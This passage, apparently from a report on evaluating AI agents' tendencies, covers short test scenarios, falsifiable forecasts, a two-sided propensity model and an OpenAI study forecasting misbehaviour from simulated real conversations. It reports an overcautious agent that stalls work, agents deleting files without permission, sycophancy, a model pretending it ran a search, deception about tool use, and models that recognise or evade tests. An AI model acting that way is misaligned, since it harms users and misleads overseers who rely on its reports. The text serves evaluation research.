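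A test about animal welfare is closer to an ordinary choice. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter describes a benchmark question in which a tourist asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Models condemn the trek. In a newer test, the same models act as travel agents choosing from three options, one of which involves cruelty to animals, and they book the trek. The newsletter compares this to the difference between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal.

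But the question hints at the answer, because the people who compare treks with sanctuaries are mostly animal advocates. A booking agent with three listings may not notice that the choice is an ethical one. Asking separate copies of the model whether any of the listings would harm an animal would help test that.

### The case for short scenarios

Short scenarios are quick to write. The newsletter estimates that a realistic simulation of a long task, with memory and several agents, could take a researcher a week to build. If six details of the folder scenario are open, with two options for each, an evaluator can write all 64 combinations as paragraphs in far less time than it would take to build 64 simulations. A short text also makes it easier to see exactly what changed between versions.

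There is also evidence that a scaffold needn't change much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. In two of the scaffolds, the average safety score stayed within two percentage points of the direct one. The third, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so most copies were answering a different question from the benchmark's.

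These averages hide large differences. On the benchmark for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the same splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions typically changed scores by 5 to 20 points, though Gringras used different scoring methods for the two formats. The results support generalising from a bare model to some scaffolded ones, but they don't test the step from answering to acting, because the benchmarks asked for answers even inside a scaffold.

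Short scenarios may be most useful for deciding which long ones to build. An evaluator could run all 64 paragraphs, then build full offices for the versions with the highest and lowest deletion rates, plus a few chosen at random. The random ones help catch details that matter only to an agent, such as a tool that keeps returning errors.

Validation can also justify more trust in a short test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying a questionnaire, in various scaffolds, on models trained to have a known bad tendency. If the questionnaire detects the tendency often enough, it has at least some validity, though a model that hides its behaviour may still go undetected.

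### Forecasts that can fail

The decisive check on any test scenario is whether evaluators can use it to predict something they didn't already know. They first write down a forecast, including how to measure the behaviour and how large an error would count as a failure, and then compare it with the agent's behaviour in new scenarios or real use. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that a new agent will behave like the last one.

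Suppose that in the laboratory the agent deletes files without asking at the four rates in the earlier table, and the firm says that 80% of its folders have a backup and 90% of owners are reachable. If having a backup and having a reachable owner are independent, the forecast is the 12.5% calculated earlier. The firm then tries the agent on 200 real requests, secretly diverting every deleted file to a holding area so that no work is lost. The agent deletes without asking in 50 of them, or 25%. If the forecast were right, the number would rarely exceed 35, so the forecast has failed.

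The firm can use its logs to help find out why. If owners were reachable in only 60% of the requests, the four laboratory rates predict 24.6%, almost exactly what happened. That would mean the scenarios were sound and the error was in the guess about the owners. If owners were reachable 90% of the time, as expected, the agent must behave differently in the firm than it did in the test.

### Too little and too much of a tendency

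Predicting how a system will handle tasks nobody has tried requires a model of how its tendencies affect them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that more capability usually helps, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. A reckless folder agent destroys the firm's only copy, and an overcautious one is still asking questions when the disk fills up. Each task therefore has an "ideal band" from l to u on a scale for the propensity, and a system at level θ succeeds with probability

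P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first σ rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The number a sets how sharply they rise and fall, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. At either limit, P is about 50%. If u is infinite, no level is too high, and the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities.

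Enrichments can move the band. Suppose that on a scale of caution, the folder task has a band from −3 to 1 if there is a backup and a deadline tonight, and from 0 to 4 if the folder is the only copy. With a = 1.65 and A = 1.075, an agent at level 1 succeeds in 54% of runs with the backup and 90% with the only copy. A more cautious agent, at level 2, succeeds in every run with the only copy but in just 17% with the backup. The firm therefore can't choose between the agents just by comparing how cautious they are.

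Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the bands from written rubrics, then estimated each system's θ from its successes and failures. When they used system prompts to push models towards or away from a tendency in seven steps, the estimates usually followed those steps closely.

The researchers also tested whether information about propensities improves forecasts of which questions a model will answer correctly. Half of their 360 questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model could fail by answering too readily or by holding back. They started with forecasts based on 18 capabilities that a question might demand, then added a rating for the tendency to answer or hold back. This improved the forecasts slightly. The probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure rose by about 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 for models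 with a neutral prompt.

On six existing benchmarks, propensity ratings raised this probability by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the forecasting method. They made no significant difference when the method had already learned from other questions in the same benchmarks. A gain this small would change few decisions. The forecasts used ratings of the questions rather than the systems' estimated θ, so they test the two-sided curve only indirectly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but haven't tested that yet.

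### Tests made from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in real use. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools, and the rate they found was the forecast. After the new model's release, the same graders measured the rate in its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

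In a sample of real conversations, common situations appear about as often as they do in use, so evaluators don't have to guess how much weight to give each situation, as they would with invented scenarios.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test, because Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude forecast can achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

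The method was more useful when something changed. Among the GPT-5.4 rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 cases. It also predicted the direction of such changes correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older set of tests made from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. (This comparison covers only disallowed content. For all kinds of misbehaviour, the figure was 84%.)

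The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the original rates had to come from the test software. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a company testing its own product can get a rate badly wrong if its test software differs from the software used in the real product.

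The simulated conversations also looked much less like tests than traditional test transcripts did. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traditional transcripts as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

If a grader overlooks a kind of misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show what users will do with a new feature. Most outsiders have no access to private conversations. Using WildChat, which is public but dates from 2023 and 2024, increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

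Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and services that change. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues used another model to generate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the rate was 11.6%. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, but that is an easier test than forecasting a new model's rates.

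### Realism against control

Real sessions show how often an agent deletes folders, but not which detail led it to delete them. Firms with backups probably also have tidier drives and staff who are easier to reach, so if the agent deletes more often in those firms, the backup may not be the reason. In an invented scenario, a tester can change only whether a backup exists, but the firm may have just six files on its drive and one employee, unlike any firm that would buy the agent.

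Realism and control are each hard to achieve on their own. Pochampally designed pairs of scenarios to differ in a single feature, but a review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. In the remaining pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.0 points instead of 41.7. The travel-agent test used saved results from real internet searches to look authentic, but at least one model remarked on a mismatch between those results and its knowledge of the world. An automated judge missed the remark, and a researcher found it by chance.

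An evaluator could combine the two by changing one detail of a real case. With the firm's permission, the evaluator could copy its drive as it stood before each of 200 past clean-up requests, then add a backup log from the night before the request to a random half of the copies. The agent would work among real clutter, and the presence of the log would not depend on anything else in the drive. But some drives would contain files that contradict the log, such as an email cancelling the backup service. The evaluator could drop those drives, which would make the sample less like the firm's real work, or edit the conflicting files too, which would change more than one detail.

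The same approach could help explain why models ask less often when they act. An evaluator could take one of Pochampally's tasks and show the proposed action in some runs, mention permission in others, and change the response format in a third set. If mentioning permission alone made models ask most of the questions they had stopped asking, a deployed agent whose instructions never mention permission would probably ask about as rarely as the models did in the tasks.
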